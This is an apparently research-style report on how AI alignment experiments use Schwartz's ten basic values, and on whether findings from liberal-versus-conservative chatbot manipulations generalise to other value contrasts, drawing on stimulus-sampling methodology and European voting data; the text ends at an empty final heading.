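# Liberal–conservative value manipulations and how far AI alignment experiments generalise

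## Schwartz's ten values and how AI experiments use them

Researchers who study how AI systems influence people often give a system a political leaning and measure its effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and had each talk to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions gave the chatbot a liberal leaning, a conservative leaning or none. Participants asked it about little-known policies, such as covenant marriage (a legal form of marriage with stricter rules on divorce), and rated their opinion before and after. The liberal chatbot lowered support for policies that conservatives favour among both Democrats and Republicans, but it raised support for policies that liberals favour no more than the neutral chatbot did. Fisher and colleagues attribute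 this to a ceiling effect, because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in a liberal direction.

In a different conversation, a user has to choose between an evening's work that could win a promotion and an evening with a friend in need, and the chatbot favours the promotion. This conflict is between one's own success and another person's welfare, rather than between two parties. The result on covenant marriage may or may not help to predict whether the user will follow the advice or trust the chatbot afterwards, depending on how the two conflicts are related. Working that out requires an account of the goals people pursue and which of them get in each other's way.

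AI researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values more than any other. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of studies that apply psychological tests to language models (the systems behind chatbots), puts his theory first among those used to assess the values models express. Much alignment research uses no such theory. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of those papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a substitute for values.

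### The ten values and their circle

In Schwartz's theory, a basic value is a broad goal that guides a person's choices across situations. Obedience, for example, can matter at work, at school, in politics and among friends. An attitude concerns one object, such as covenant marriage, and several values may lie behind it. For that reason, Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, calls it hazardous to infer someone's values from their opinions on particular issues. He writes that a person who ranks free speech first among national goals is probably tolerant, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. The warning applies to the opening case because Fisher and colleagues measured opinions on policies, not the values behind them.

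Schwartz derives the values from three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups (*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, 2021). His original theory lists ten values.

| Value | Central goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
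| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
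| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence, by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |

The four groups form two value axes. One runs from openness to change (independence and novelty) to conservation (order and continuity). The other runs from self-enhancement (one's own success and standing) to self-transcendence (the welfare of others). Hedonism shares elements of two groups and belongs wholly to neither. Conservation is not the same as political conservatism, whose relation to the ten values is a separate empirical question. A later version of the theory divides the same range into 19 narrower values, separating, for example, devotion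 to loved ones from being someone they can rely on.

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, which closes with hedonism next to stimulation. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that one action can serve both. Achievement sits beside power because seeking success and seeking authority over others tend to strengthen each other. Values on opposite sides conflict, meaning that pursuing one hinders the other. Schwartz's own example, which is close to the case of the promotion, is that seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping others who need it, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both main conflicts.

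For later reference, this report gives the groups positions in degrees, with openness to change at 0°, self-transcendence at 90°, conservation at 180° and self-enhancement at 270°. Each axis then joins two groups that lie 180° apart, the axes cross at a right angle, and hedonism falls at about 315°. The even spacing is a simplification, because the theory fixes only the order of the values and which of them oppose each other.

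Groups that lie 90° apart are also related. Openness to change and self-enhancement both concern outcomes for oneself, which Schwartz's theory treats as a personal focus. Conservation and self-transcendence concern outcomes for other people and for society, a social focus. A user who likes the chatbot that favours the promotion may therefore care about success in particular, or may like advice that puts the individual first.

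The circle also implies that if a trait correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall step by step in both directions round the circle, to a low point on the far side. Schwartz's example is religiosity, which should correlate most with tradition and least with hedonism. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, report the correlations for a sample of 54,673 residents of 29 European countries. Self-rated religiosity correlates at 0.30 with tradition. In one direction, the correlation falls to 0.12 for conformity, 0.11 for security, −0.04 for both power and achievement, and −0.18 for hedonism. In the other, it falls to 0.02 for benevolence, 0.01 for universalism, −0.13 for self-direction, −0.14 for stimulation and the same −0.18 for hedonism. The order matches the prediction, but the steps are very uneven.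 Benevolence is next to tradition on the circle, yet its correlation with religiosity is close to zero. On this evidence, the circle predicts the order of effects better than their size.

### How researchers measure value priorities

Researchers measure the ten values with two families of questionnaire. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 abstract terms, such as pleasure or social justice, each with a short gloss. Respondents first pick their most and least important values as anchors, then rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people without mentioning values, for instance someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things (power), or someone who wants justice for everybody, including strangers (universalism). Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a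 six-point scale.

The shortest portrait version has 21 items and takes two to five minutes, which suits experiments that need most of a participant's time for something else. It has two items for each value except universalism, which has three, according to the scoring rules that GESIS, a German social-science institute, publishes. Scores based on so few items are less reliable. Schwartz gives the average internal consistency of the ten scores as 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the newest and longest portrait version, on a scale where 1 would mean that the items for a value always agree. Experiments that use the short form to sort people by their values will therefore put some of them in the wrong group.

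Raw ratings carry a further problem. Some people rate nearly everything as important and others keep to the middle of the scale, so a 5 from one respondent may mean less than a 4 from another. Schwartz argues that trade-offs between values guide behaviour, and that researchers should therefore measure how important a value is relative to the same person's other values. This relative importance is the person's value priority. One standard way to obtain it is centring, which subtracts the person's average rating:

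*priority of a value = mean rating of that value's items − mean rating of all items*

Suppose a questionnaire covers only benevolence, achievement and security, with one item each. Anna rates them 6, 5 and 4. Subtracting her average of 5 gives centred scores of +1, 0 and −1. Ben rates them 3, 4 and 2, so his average is 3 and his centred scores are 0, +1 and −1. Ben's highest centred score is for achievement, while Anna's is for benevolence, even though her raw rating for achievement is higher than his (5 against 4). An experimenter testing an appeal to career success on people who value success above their other values would therefore choose Ben.

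Centring doesn't change the differences between one person's scores. Anna's benevolence score is one point higher than her achievement score both before and after the subtraction. Raw and centred scores therefore give the same result if researchers only check which of two values a participant ranks higher, but they may give different results if researchers compare participants with one another or correlate a value with participants' trust in a chatbot.

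Borg and Bardi detail a drawback of this correction. When a questionnaire gives each value the same number of items, a person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores elsewhere. Partly for this arithmetical reason, centring weakens positive correlations and strengthens negative ones. Before centring, most pairs of the ten values correlate positively (between 76% and 100% of pairs, depending on the sample), so people who rate benevolence highly do not usually dismiss achievement. The theory's claim that values conflict is therefore best understood as a claim about which value a person gives up when they cannot have both.

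Borg and Bardi also doubt that the average rating is just noise. In their European data, people with a higher average report a stronger sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). Removing the average lowers the correlation between self-direction and this sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. They interpret a high average as a sign that someone is guided by values in general, but leave open whether researchers should centre the ratings. The relative score is clearly the one to use in an experiment about a choice between two options, but whether an appeal to values moves a person at all may also depend on the average.

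### Three kinds of experiment

AI researchers use value contrasts in three kinds of experiment, which differ in what the researcher varies and in what the researcher measures.

In a persuasion experiment, the AI argues for a position and the outcome is how much people's views change. Fisher and colleagues varied the chatbot's leaning by adding an instruction before every message, along with further instructions for each topic. They checked the leanings with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. The neutral chatbot declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none. The researchers measured the change in each participant's rating on a seven-point scale and, in a second task, the change in how participants divided a city budget. Because they assigned the leanings at random, a difference from the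 neutral group is an effect of the leaning. Among Democrats asked about a conservative policy, the odds of a more conservative shift were somewhat under half as high with the liberal chatbot as with the neutral one (coefficient −0.85). The design accounts for participants' own values only through party membership, and the chatbot did not adapt its arguments to the participant.

A value-match experiment varies the fit between the AI's values and the participant's. The researcher first measures which values each participant ranks higher and then builds the treatment around that ranking, so the same reply can match Anna's values and conflict with Ben's. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain the 21-item portrait questionnaire and showed them advice on eight everyday dilemmas. The advice could match a participant's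 values in the decision it recommended, the reasons it gave, or both. In one dilemma, the user can go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranks benevolence above achievement, one advisor recommends the party because being there shows care. Another also recommends the party, but because turning up displays competence and builds a reputation. A third recommends staying at home because caring for a friend includes not overextending oneself.

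Park and colleagues also measured a different outcome from that of a persuasion experiment. They recorded which advisor participants would rather ask, and which, if any, they would let draft a message or act for them. They did not test whether anyone changed their mind about the party. Another possible outcome measure comes from Hegemann and colleagues, who built a 13-item scale measuring whether users think a system understands what matters to them and reflects it in its behaviour. An experimenter would still have to compare this perceived match with the match on the questionnaire.

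The remaining kind, the value-induction experiment, does not need human participants. The researcher prompts or trains a model to hold a value and measures what the model then does. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses prompts to assign Schwartz values to a model and measures how closely its questionnaire answers resemble human data. Its findings concern only the model's behaviour, not its internal states, and the wording of the prompts may substantially affect the resemblance. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses ratings from value surveys as a training signal, and its tests include unseen survey questions and benchmarks of behaviour. Such tests matter because a model can learn to answer a value survey differently without changing much else. Training can also have wider effects. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training a model on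 positive or neutral values can make it less safe or more prone to present itself as human-like.

Models also have leanings before an experiment induces any value. In studies from 2023 and 2024 that *Large Language Model Psychometrics* summarises, models tended to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and to reject power and achievement, which is a lean towards the social focus on Schwartz's circle. Current models may differ, but the finding is a reason to be careful with control conditions. A chatbot that is neutral about political parties may still be far from neutral between friendship and career success, just as Fisher's neutral chatbot shifted people's views on some policies.

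A single-axis manipulation varies an AI system's values along one contrast, such as liberal against conservative. Any of the three kinds of experiment can contain one. The contrast need not lie exactly on either of Schwartz's two axes, and a political label may well shift several of the ten values at once. The treatment still counts as single-axis because those values move together. Fisher's chatbot could become more liberal or more conservative, but no condition made it favour achievement over benevolence while its politics stayed the same.

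Park and colleagues' design is broader because it covers both axes. Each of their eight dilemmas is an opposite-pole conflict, in which the two options appeal to values at opposite ends of the same axis, and there are four dilemmas on each axis. The dilemma about the birthday and the presentation is similar to the question about the promotion. Designs that include this second conflict, between self-enhancement and self-transcendence, test values that alignment research has covered unevenly. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers, most of them from 2019 to January 2024, against a list of basic human values. They found that researchers often overlook many of these values, and gave loyalty and environmental protection as examples. Schwartz counts loyalty under benevolence and environmental protection under universalism,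 so both belong to self-transcendence, as does helping the friend in need.

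## What it takes to generalise from one value contrast to others

Suppose an experimenter gives a chatbot a liberal or a conservative leaning and finds that participants trust it more when its politics match theirs. The experimenter could conclude that people trust a chatbot more when it shares their politics or, more broadly, when it shares their values. The broader conclusion also covers a user choosing between working for a promotion and helping a friend, a choice no participant faced.

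*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, opens with a similar choice. Three nouns, including "chair" and "tree", activate a brain region more than three verbs, including "run" and "speak", and the researcher must decide whether to write about those six words or about nouns and verbs in general. Most would write about nouns and verbs in general, since single words interest them only as examples of something broader. Alignment researchers reasonably want to write about values in general for the same reason, but that is not evidence that other nouns and verbs, or other values, behave like the ones in the experiment.

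### The argument and its premises

The case against the ambitious version has four premises.

1. The treatment varies the AI system's values along one contrast.
2. The conclusion is about values, or about alignment with values, in general.
3. The conclusion follows from the result only if other contrasts, such as achievement against benevolence, would have had similar effects.
4. An experiment with one contrast gives no estimate of how much the effect varies between contrasts.

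If all four hold, the experiment's data do not support the general conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but the researcher needs another reason to believe that different contrasts have similar effects.

A study's design shows how many value contrasts it tests, but whether its conclusion is about values in general depends on how the researcher words it. Fisher and colleagues wrote about political decision-making, so the argument against generalising from one contrast does not affect their main claim. It does apply to a researcher who varies political leaning and then writes about "aligned" AI. Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, describes the same gap between claim and test across psychology, where most hypotheses are verbal but the tests are statistical. He argues that a test bears on a hypothesis only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations.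 "Value match" covers birthday parties and promotions as well as political parties and policies, but a test with liberal and conservative chatbots covers only the political cases.

How similar the effects must be across value contrasts depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a value match raises trust needs effects in the same direction on other contrasts. Claiming that it raises trust by half a point also requires effects of about the same size.

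The lack of any estimate of variation is a matter of arithmetic. The usual way to measure how much a set of effects varies is to add up their squared distances from their average and divide by the number of effects minus one. With a single effect, this means dividing zero by zero. A published margin of error does not fill the gap because it normally covers differences between participants only. The result of a single-contrast experiment has three parts:

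*measured effect = average effect over all contrasts + deviation of this contrast from that average + sampling error*

Recruiting more participants reduces sampling error but doesn't change how far the effect for one value contrast differs from the average across contrasts. If value matches raise trust by 0.3 points on average but by 0.6 points in politics, a larger political experiment gives a more precise estimate of the 0.6. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes the related point that when the materials are themselves a sample, statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) typically does not approach 1, however many people take part.

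### What a single contrast stands for

The methodologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell wrote in 1979 that a study's construct validity is threatened when the procedure meant to represent a cause could equally represent something else. A liberal and a conservative chatbot differ in the values they express, the party they resemble, the policies they favour and the vocabulary they use. Participants who trust the chatbot on their own side may be responding to any of these differences. If the experiment has no other contrast, researchers who label the cause "value match" are guessing which difference matters.

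Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, apply Cook and Campbell's idea to experiments that use one example to represent a category. In one of their illustrations, shoppers have to walk past either a man, Stan, or a woman, Mary, standing in the aisle, and they leave more room for Stan. This result doesn't show that people give men more space than women, and testing more shoppers wouldn't help, because the study would still include only one man and one woman. Wells and Windschitl recommend stimulus sampling, which means using several examples of each category.

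Their best evidence comes from research on whether jurors believe children. Some studies had found child witnesses less credible than adults, some equally credible, and some more credible. Most had filmed a single child and a single adult reading the same script. Wells and two colleagues instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven people judge each witness. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups, so a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of being more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier studies had contradicted each other because they had compared one particular child with one adult.

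An unlucky choice of example can reverse a result. Wells and Windschitl imagine that adult witnesses are more credible than child witnesses on average, and that the two groups overlap by about half. A researcher who draws one witness from each group then has a 10.7% chance of picking a child who is more credible than the adult. With an overlap of 71%, the chance is nearly 23%. They call this reversal a diametrical error, and adding participants makes it worse because the wrong result becomes statistically significant. Similarly, a value match could raise trust on most contrasts but lower it on the one an experimenter happened to choose.

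A match effect, where the liberal chatbot does well with liberals and the conservative one with conservatives, is still open to this criticism. The effect is a statistical interaction between the chatbot's leaning and the participant's, which may seem to rule out a quirk of either chatbot as the explanation. Wells and Windschitl reject this defence for examples like Stan and Mary. If only male shoppers gave Stan more room, the explanation could still be something about Stan to which men react. Similarly, liberals and conservatives may each prefer the chatbot that sounds like their own party, and a user choosing between a promotion and a friend has no party to recognise.

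A large effect doesn't show that a result generalises, since comparing the most credible child with the least credible adult would also produce a very large one. Nor does a result generalise just because the liberal–conservative contrast seems the obvious example of a conflict of values. A researcher testing whether rock music disturbs learning more than classical music does might compare the Rolling Stones with Beethoven because each seems typical, but Wells and Windschitl argue that both are probably closer to the ideal of their category than to its average. They also suspect that the need for sampling is easiest to miss with well-formed, stereotyped groups, and political camps are clearly such groups.

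Psychologists often miss the problem. Wells and Windschitl gave academics and students a description of an invented study in which one man and one woman asked passers-by for directions. The man got help more often, and the fictional researcher concluded that the gender of the person asking affects how often people help. Only 8% of the academic staff objected that the study needed other men and women when the description referred to "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", compared with 63% when it used the names Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Readers of AI experiments can similarly replace "a value-aligned chatbot" with "a chatbot with the participant's politics" when they read a paper.

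The criticism applies only to what the experimenter manipulates. Fisher and colleagues used the same policy topics with every chatbot, so a peculiarity of one topic, such as covenant marriage, cannot explain a difference between the chatbots, though the difference might be larger or smaller on other topics. The criticism does apply to the chatbots' political leaning, because that is what differed between conditions. Adding topics or rewording the instructions would show whether the political result is robust, but would not add a second value contrast.

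### Sampling or theory

How many contrasts a researcher needs, and how to choose them, depends on their purpose. One tradition treats them as a sample from a wider population. It goes back at least to a 1964 paper by the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, and Herbert Clark made it influential in 1973. Wolsiefer and colleagues, who cite Clark as well as later work by Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), explain that when an analysis ignores differences between stimuli, the researcher can generalise to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same stimuli. Research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bolder decisions than individuals, shows what can go wrong. Almost all of it used a single set of decision problems, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

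Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with this tradition. He and two colleagues propose choosing stimuli to rule out other explanations of the effect rather than to represent the stimuli left out. Five to ten are then often enough, and the consistency of their results matters more than the average. (He contrasts this with earlier work on external validity, although Wells and Windschitl were already worried about rival explanations.)

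Simonsohn reanalyses a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. Across 20 pairs of stories, the average rating was 3.20 in one condition and 2.55 in the other, but nearly half the pairs showed no effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables, and Simonsohn suggests that participants wanted to get him help. In another study, undergraduates chose partners from photographs. Pose seemed to make no difference for Black partners, who were chosen 22% or 23% of the time whether their pose was expansive or constricted. Yet one of these men was chosen 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% in an expansive one. Likewise, an average match effect near zero across all ten values could result from strong effects in opposite directions cancelling out.

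The published replies to Yarkoni question whether sampling can work at all. *There is no generalizability crisis* rejects his diagnosis on the grounds that nobody can define the full set of ways to put a psychological concept into practice, and that a concept is more than the procedures that stand for it. This objection is weaker for value contrasts than for most concepts because Schwartz's theory provides a list of values. Ten values form 45 pairs, and an experimenter can say which of them a design includes. But the list depends on the theory (the version with 19 values has 171 pairs), and nobody can list every way of making a chatbot sound benevolent.

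*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), also a reply to Yarkoni, argues that generalisation comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common. Repeated observation is an especially poor guide in psychology, because people behave differently once they know more. A match effect has at least two possible explanations. Users may trust a chatbot that shares their values because they expect it to choose as they would, in which case the effect should also appear when the choice is between career success and friendship. Or they may trust it because it sounds like their party, in which case the effect should disappear there. An experimenter can find out which by testing that one contrast, but not by running ten more experiments with politically biased chatbots, so the choice of contrasts matters at least as much as their number.

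### What an angled contrast measures

Schwartz's circle makes it possible to work out what one contrast leaves open. Let *x* be the effect of a value match on the axis from openness to change to conservation, measured as the gain in trust, in points on a rating scale, when the chatbot takes the participant's side. Let *y* be the same effect on the axis from self-transcendence to self-enhancement. With openness to change at 0° and self-transcendence at 90°, a contrast that points in direction φ has a component of cos φ along the openness axis and sin φ along the self-transcendence axis. If the effects of the components simply add up, the experimenter measures

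*E(φ) = x·cos φ + y·sin φ*

This is *x* alone at 0° and *y* alone at 90°. At 45°, one chatbot leans towards both openness and self-transcendence, while its opposite leans towards conservation and self-enhancement. The cosine and sine are both about 0.71, so the result gives the two effects equal weight. The table shows the results for four contrasts under three assumptions about how a match works.

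| Direction of the contrast | Match matters only on the openness axis (*x* = 0.6, *y* = 0) | Match matters equally on both axes (*x* = 0.3, *y* = 0.3) | Match backfires on the self-transcendence axis (*x* = 0.9, *y* = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (openness to change against conservation) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 45° (a mixture of both axes) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 90° (self-transcendence against self-enhancement) | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
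| 315° (personal against social focus) | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

An experimenter who works at 45° gets 0.42 in all three cases, and would get it for any *x* and *y* that add up to 0.6, so the result can't show which case is true. But the effect differs between the cases for the user with the promotion and the friend, whose choice lies at 90°. Sharing that user's values would make no difference to trust in one case, raise it by 0.3 points in another and lower it by 0.3 points in the third.

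A second contrast at 315° separates the cases. Adding its result to the result at 45° and dividing by √2 gives *x*, and subtracting it from the result at 45° and dividing by √2 gives *y*. The second contrast has to point in a clearly different direction from the first. A second contrast at 50° would produce 0.39 and 0.42 in the first two cases, a gap few experiments could detect. Repeating a political experiment with another country's parties would therefore add little if those parties differ along nearly the same line.

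The formula makes the strong assumption that effects are linear. This means that a match on one axis has the same effect whatever happens on the other, that half as strong a leaning has half the effect, and that moving the chatbot to the opposite pole reverses the effect at full size. Real users may not behave like this. Someone might stop trusting a chatbot after any serious disagreement, however much they otherwise have in common. Fisher and colleagues' ceiling effect on liberal policies is also non-linear, though it concerns persuasion rather than trust. The even spacing of the circle is another simplification, so researchers know the angle of a real contrast only roughly. The ambiguity at 45° does not depend on linearity, because one measurement cannot determine two unknowns. Linearity matters when a researcher who knows *x* and *y* wants to predict the effect of an untested contrast.

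The formula also holds only if the participant agrees with the chatbot on both axes. For example, a user might value independence but put success above helping others. A chatbot at 45° matches this user on the openness axis but conflicts with them on the other, so the second term changes sign and the effect becomes *x*·cos φ − *y*·sin φ. If everyone completes a values questionnaire and the sample includes enough such people, comparing them with fully matched participants can separate *x* from *y* within a single-contrast experiment. This evidence is weaker than that from a second treatment, because the experimenter can randomly assign chatbots but not values, and people with different values also differ in other ways.

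### The case for narrow designs

Mook (1983), in *In Defense of External Invalidity*, argues that critics often fault experimenters for failing to generalise when the experimenters never meant to. An experimenter may be testing what a theory predicts for the laboratory, or showing that something can occur even if it rarely does, and one case is enough to show that. For example, a sound experiment in which trust depends on a chatbot's politics gives good reason to doubt that people judge its advice on its merits regardless of its values. Adding contrasts for hedonism or tradition would not strengthen that evidence much. Similarly, if a large, careful political experiment finds no match effect, it is hard to maintain that every value match raises trust.

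An experimenter who wants to find out whether an effect can occur at all is right to choose a contrast that is likely to produce it. Brauer and Kennedy (2023), in *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur*, compare this to finding out whether anyone can cut down a tree a foot thick with a hand saw, where the sensible test is to give the biggest, sharpest saw to a strong and experienced logger. Political leaning may be a similarly favourable choice for AI experiments because many participants recognise it at once and care about it. For the same reason, it may be a poor guide to the size of match effects for other value contrasts, just as the logger's time is a poor guide to how long other people would need.

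Brauer and Kennedy value such demonstrations, and cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which ordinary people followed instructions to give a stranger electric shocks. But they complain that social psychologists seldom go on to ask whether an effect occurs reasonably often in people's lives. They give the example of a study in which researchers used ten invented names for food additives and found that people judged the additives with hard-to-pronounce names to be more harmful. Another team got the same result with the same ten names, but the effect vanished when they used 50 new names generated by a standard procedure. Repeating the study with the original names had confirmed only that the effect holds for those names.

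To estimate the typical size of match effects, researchers need to test a sample of value contrasts and measure how much the effects differ. A large average effect is not enough to show that matches matter for every value, because one clear exception would refute that claim. Researchers must either test each value or have a well-supported theory of why the effect should appear for all of them.

Psychology's general record cannot replace such evidence. An analysis from 1999 compared laboratory and field studies of 38 topics and concluded that laboratory results carry over well to the field. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) extended the comparison to 217 pairs of laboratory and field results and found that how well results carried over varied considerably with the subfield, the topic and the size of the effect. Results from industrial and organisational psychology carried over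 most reliably. Mitchell's comparison concerns generalising from laboratory to field rather than from one value to another, but it gives little reason to assume that results carry over at a standard rate.

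## Where liberal and conservative views fall among the ten values

In surveys of voters, the divide between liberals and conservatives does not match either of Schwartz's two axes. If it did, the values on one axis would separate the two camps and the values on the other would not. Most of these surveys are European and compare left with right, terms that Americans have long used interchangeably with liberal and conservative.

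In *Personality and Politics*, Caprara, Schwartz and colleagues (2006) studied 3,044 people who had voted for one of the two main coalitions in Italy's 2001 national election. The centre-right had stressed enterprise, security and the family, and the centre-left welfare, equality and tolerance. Between 9 and 27 months after the election, psychology students in Rome each collected answers from six people, so the sample is not representative. Participants completed a 40-item version of the portrait questionnaire. The researchers centred the scores and correlated them with the vote, controlling for age, gender, income and education. A positive number in the table means people who gave the value a higher priority were more likely to have voted centre-left.

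| Value | Group | Correlation with a centre-left vote |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Self-transcendence | 0.28 |
| Benevolence | Self-transcendence | 0.18 |
| Tradition | Conservation | −0.07 |
| Conformity | Conservation | −0.10 |
| Security | Conservation | −0.20 |
| Power | Self-enhancement | −0.14 |
| Achievement | Self-enhancement | −0.08 |
| Hedonism | Between self-enhancement and openness to change | −0.01 |
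| Stimulation | Openness to change | 0.03 |
| Self-direction | Openness to change | 0.08 |

The correlations rise and fall in a wave around the circle, as the theory predicts, but the highest (universalism) and the lowest (security) are on different axes. Caprara and colleagues had expected power to have the lowest correlation, because the centre-right coalition supported the market economy. They suggest that the coalition's emphasis on family and national security may have attracted more voters than its emphasis on business did. Independence and novelty hardly distinguish the two sides, although many people would associate them with liberals.

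The researchers also entered all ten values into one regression to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. One more point of universalism multiplied the odds of a centre-left vote by about 2.5, and one more point of security roughly halved them. Conformity, tradition and power had smaller effects. Benevolence and achievement, the values at stake in a choice between a friend and a promotion, had no significant effect.

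Values also predict an individual's vote only loosely. Together with age, gender, income and education, they classified 66.5% of voters correctly, while guessing centre-left for everyone in the sample would have been right 56.4% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen centre-left voter gives universalism a higher priority than a randomly chosen centre-right voter about 66% of the time. For achievement, the centre-right voter's priority is higher about 55% of the time. Matching chatbots to participants by party therefore does very little to match them on achievement.

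### Cultural and economic conservatism

The Italian coalitions differed on both welfare and security, so comparing their voters can't show which values go with which disagreement. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, separated the two. For 20,464 voters in the 2014 European Social Survey, they looked up how political scientists had rated the party each person voted for. One rating covered economic policy, from redistribution and regulation on the left to low taxes and free markets on the right. The other covered cultural policy, from parties that favour wider personal freedoms to those that favour order, tradition and the nation.

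Within countries, people's values explained about 8% of the variation in the cultural position of the parties they voted for, and about 4% of the variation in economic position. Voters for economically right-wing parties gave less priority to universalism and more to power. Each extra point of universalism was associated with voting for a party 0.26 standard deviations further left on economic policy. Voters for culturally traditional parties gave more priority to security, tradition and conformity, and universalism was strongly associated with voting for culturally liberal parties. As in Italy, benevolence and achievement were not significantly associated with the party's economic position once the other values were in the model.

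Universalism is thus the one value that connects the economic left with cultural liberalism. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen suggest this is because someone who cares about the welfare of all people cannot consistently oppose some forms of inequality and accept others, whereas someone who favours free markets can be either traditional or permissive about morals. If they are right, conservatives differ from one another in their values more than people on the left do, so "conservative" is a vaguer instruction for a chatbot than "liberal".

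The psychologist John Duckitt's dual-process model offers an explanation for these differences among conservatives. People who see the world as dangerous want order and security, and tend towards authoritarianism, which means deference to authority and established norms and harshness towards those who break them. People who see the world as a ruthless competition want power and superiority, and tend towards social dominance, a preference for some groups ranking above others. Authoritarianism roughly follows the axis from openness to conservation, and social dominance the axis from self-transcendence to self-enhancement. Two people may vote for the same conservative party for different reasons. A conservative chatbot supports the same party as both of them, but the one who wants order may well put a friend before a promotion, while the one who wants to get ahead may not.

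The European results partly support the model. As it predicts, power is associated with right-wing economic views, and security, tradition and conformity with right-wing cultural views. But universalism is associated with views on both economic and cultural policy, so the ten values do not divide cleanly between the two processes.

### How the pattern changes between countries

The values that separate parties depend on what the parties are arguing about. Caprara and colleagues summarise earlier research, including a comparison of 14 democracies. In Israel in 1988, where parties disagreed over religious practice and secular lifestyles, the main division was between tradition and self-direction. Where politics centred on national security and equal rights, voters divided between security and conformity on one side and universalism and self-direction on the other. Where it centred on the distribution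 of wealth, they divided between universalism and benevolence on one side and power and achievement on the other. The Israeli division runs along the openness axis and the division over wealth along the self-transcendence axis, although a journalist might describe both as left against right.

The link between values and voting also depends on how much parties emphasise cultural issues. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen found that among people whose parties stressed these issues heavily, each extra point of security was associated with a vote 0.39 standard deviations closer to the traditional end. Where parties gave these issues little attention, the relation was slightly negative. Values also explained more of the variation in cultural position among voters with a college degree (13%) than among the rest (5%), possibly because educated voters know better what each party stands for. A political match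 is therefore a better substitute for a value match in a sample of graduates than in the general population.

The largest contrast within Europe is between the West and the formerly communist countries. Western voters who value tradition, conformity and security tend to be on the economic right. In the six post-communist countries that Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen covered, such voters tend to be on the economic left, perhaps because people who value continuity want to keep the welfare provision they grew up with. *Political Conservatism and Left–Right Orientation in 28 Eastern and Western European Countries* covers two earlier rounds of the same survey, with about 46,000 and 51,000 respondents, and uses values to measure two aspects of conservatism: resistance to change and acceptance of inequality. Both were associated with a right-wing orientation in the West, but the results for the formerly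 communist countries were mixed.

People's own placement on a left–right scale follows a similar pattern. In long-established liberal democracies and in more traditional societies, people who value universalism and benevolence tend to place themselves on the left, and people who value conformity and tradition tend to place themselves on the right. In the liberal countries, values predict self-placement better than characteristics such as age and education do. In the traditional ones, the two predict it about equally well. In post-communist countries, values explain little of it. Nakai (2022), in *Left/Right Political Orientations and Personal Values*, compared developed countries and found that valuing equality and valuing tradition each correlate with left–right placement in relatively many of them. Equality is part of universalism, so even the most widespread pattern involves a value from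 each axis.

Some elections reverse part of the Italian pattern. In *Basic personal values, political orientation and voting decisions in national election 2011* (2012), a study published in Polish, right-wing voters scored higher than other voters on tradition, conformity and benevolence, and lower on self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and achievement. The results for benevolence and achievement were the reverse of those in Italy in 2001. The value differences between voters in 2011 were closer to a contrast between social and personal focus than to either of the theory's axes. An experiment that tested value matches with the parties from the 2011 election would therefore vary a different combination of values from one that used Italian parties, even if the chatbots had the same two labels.

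### Does a diagonal contrast cover both axes?

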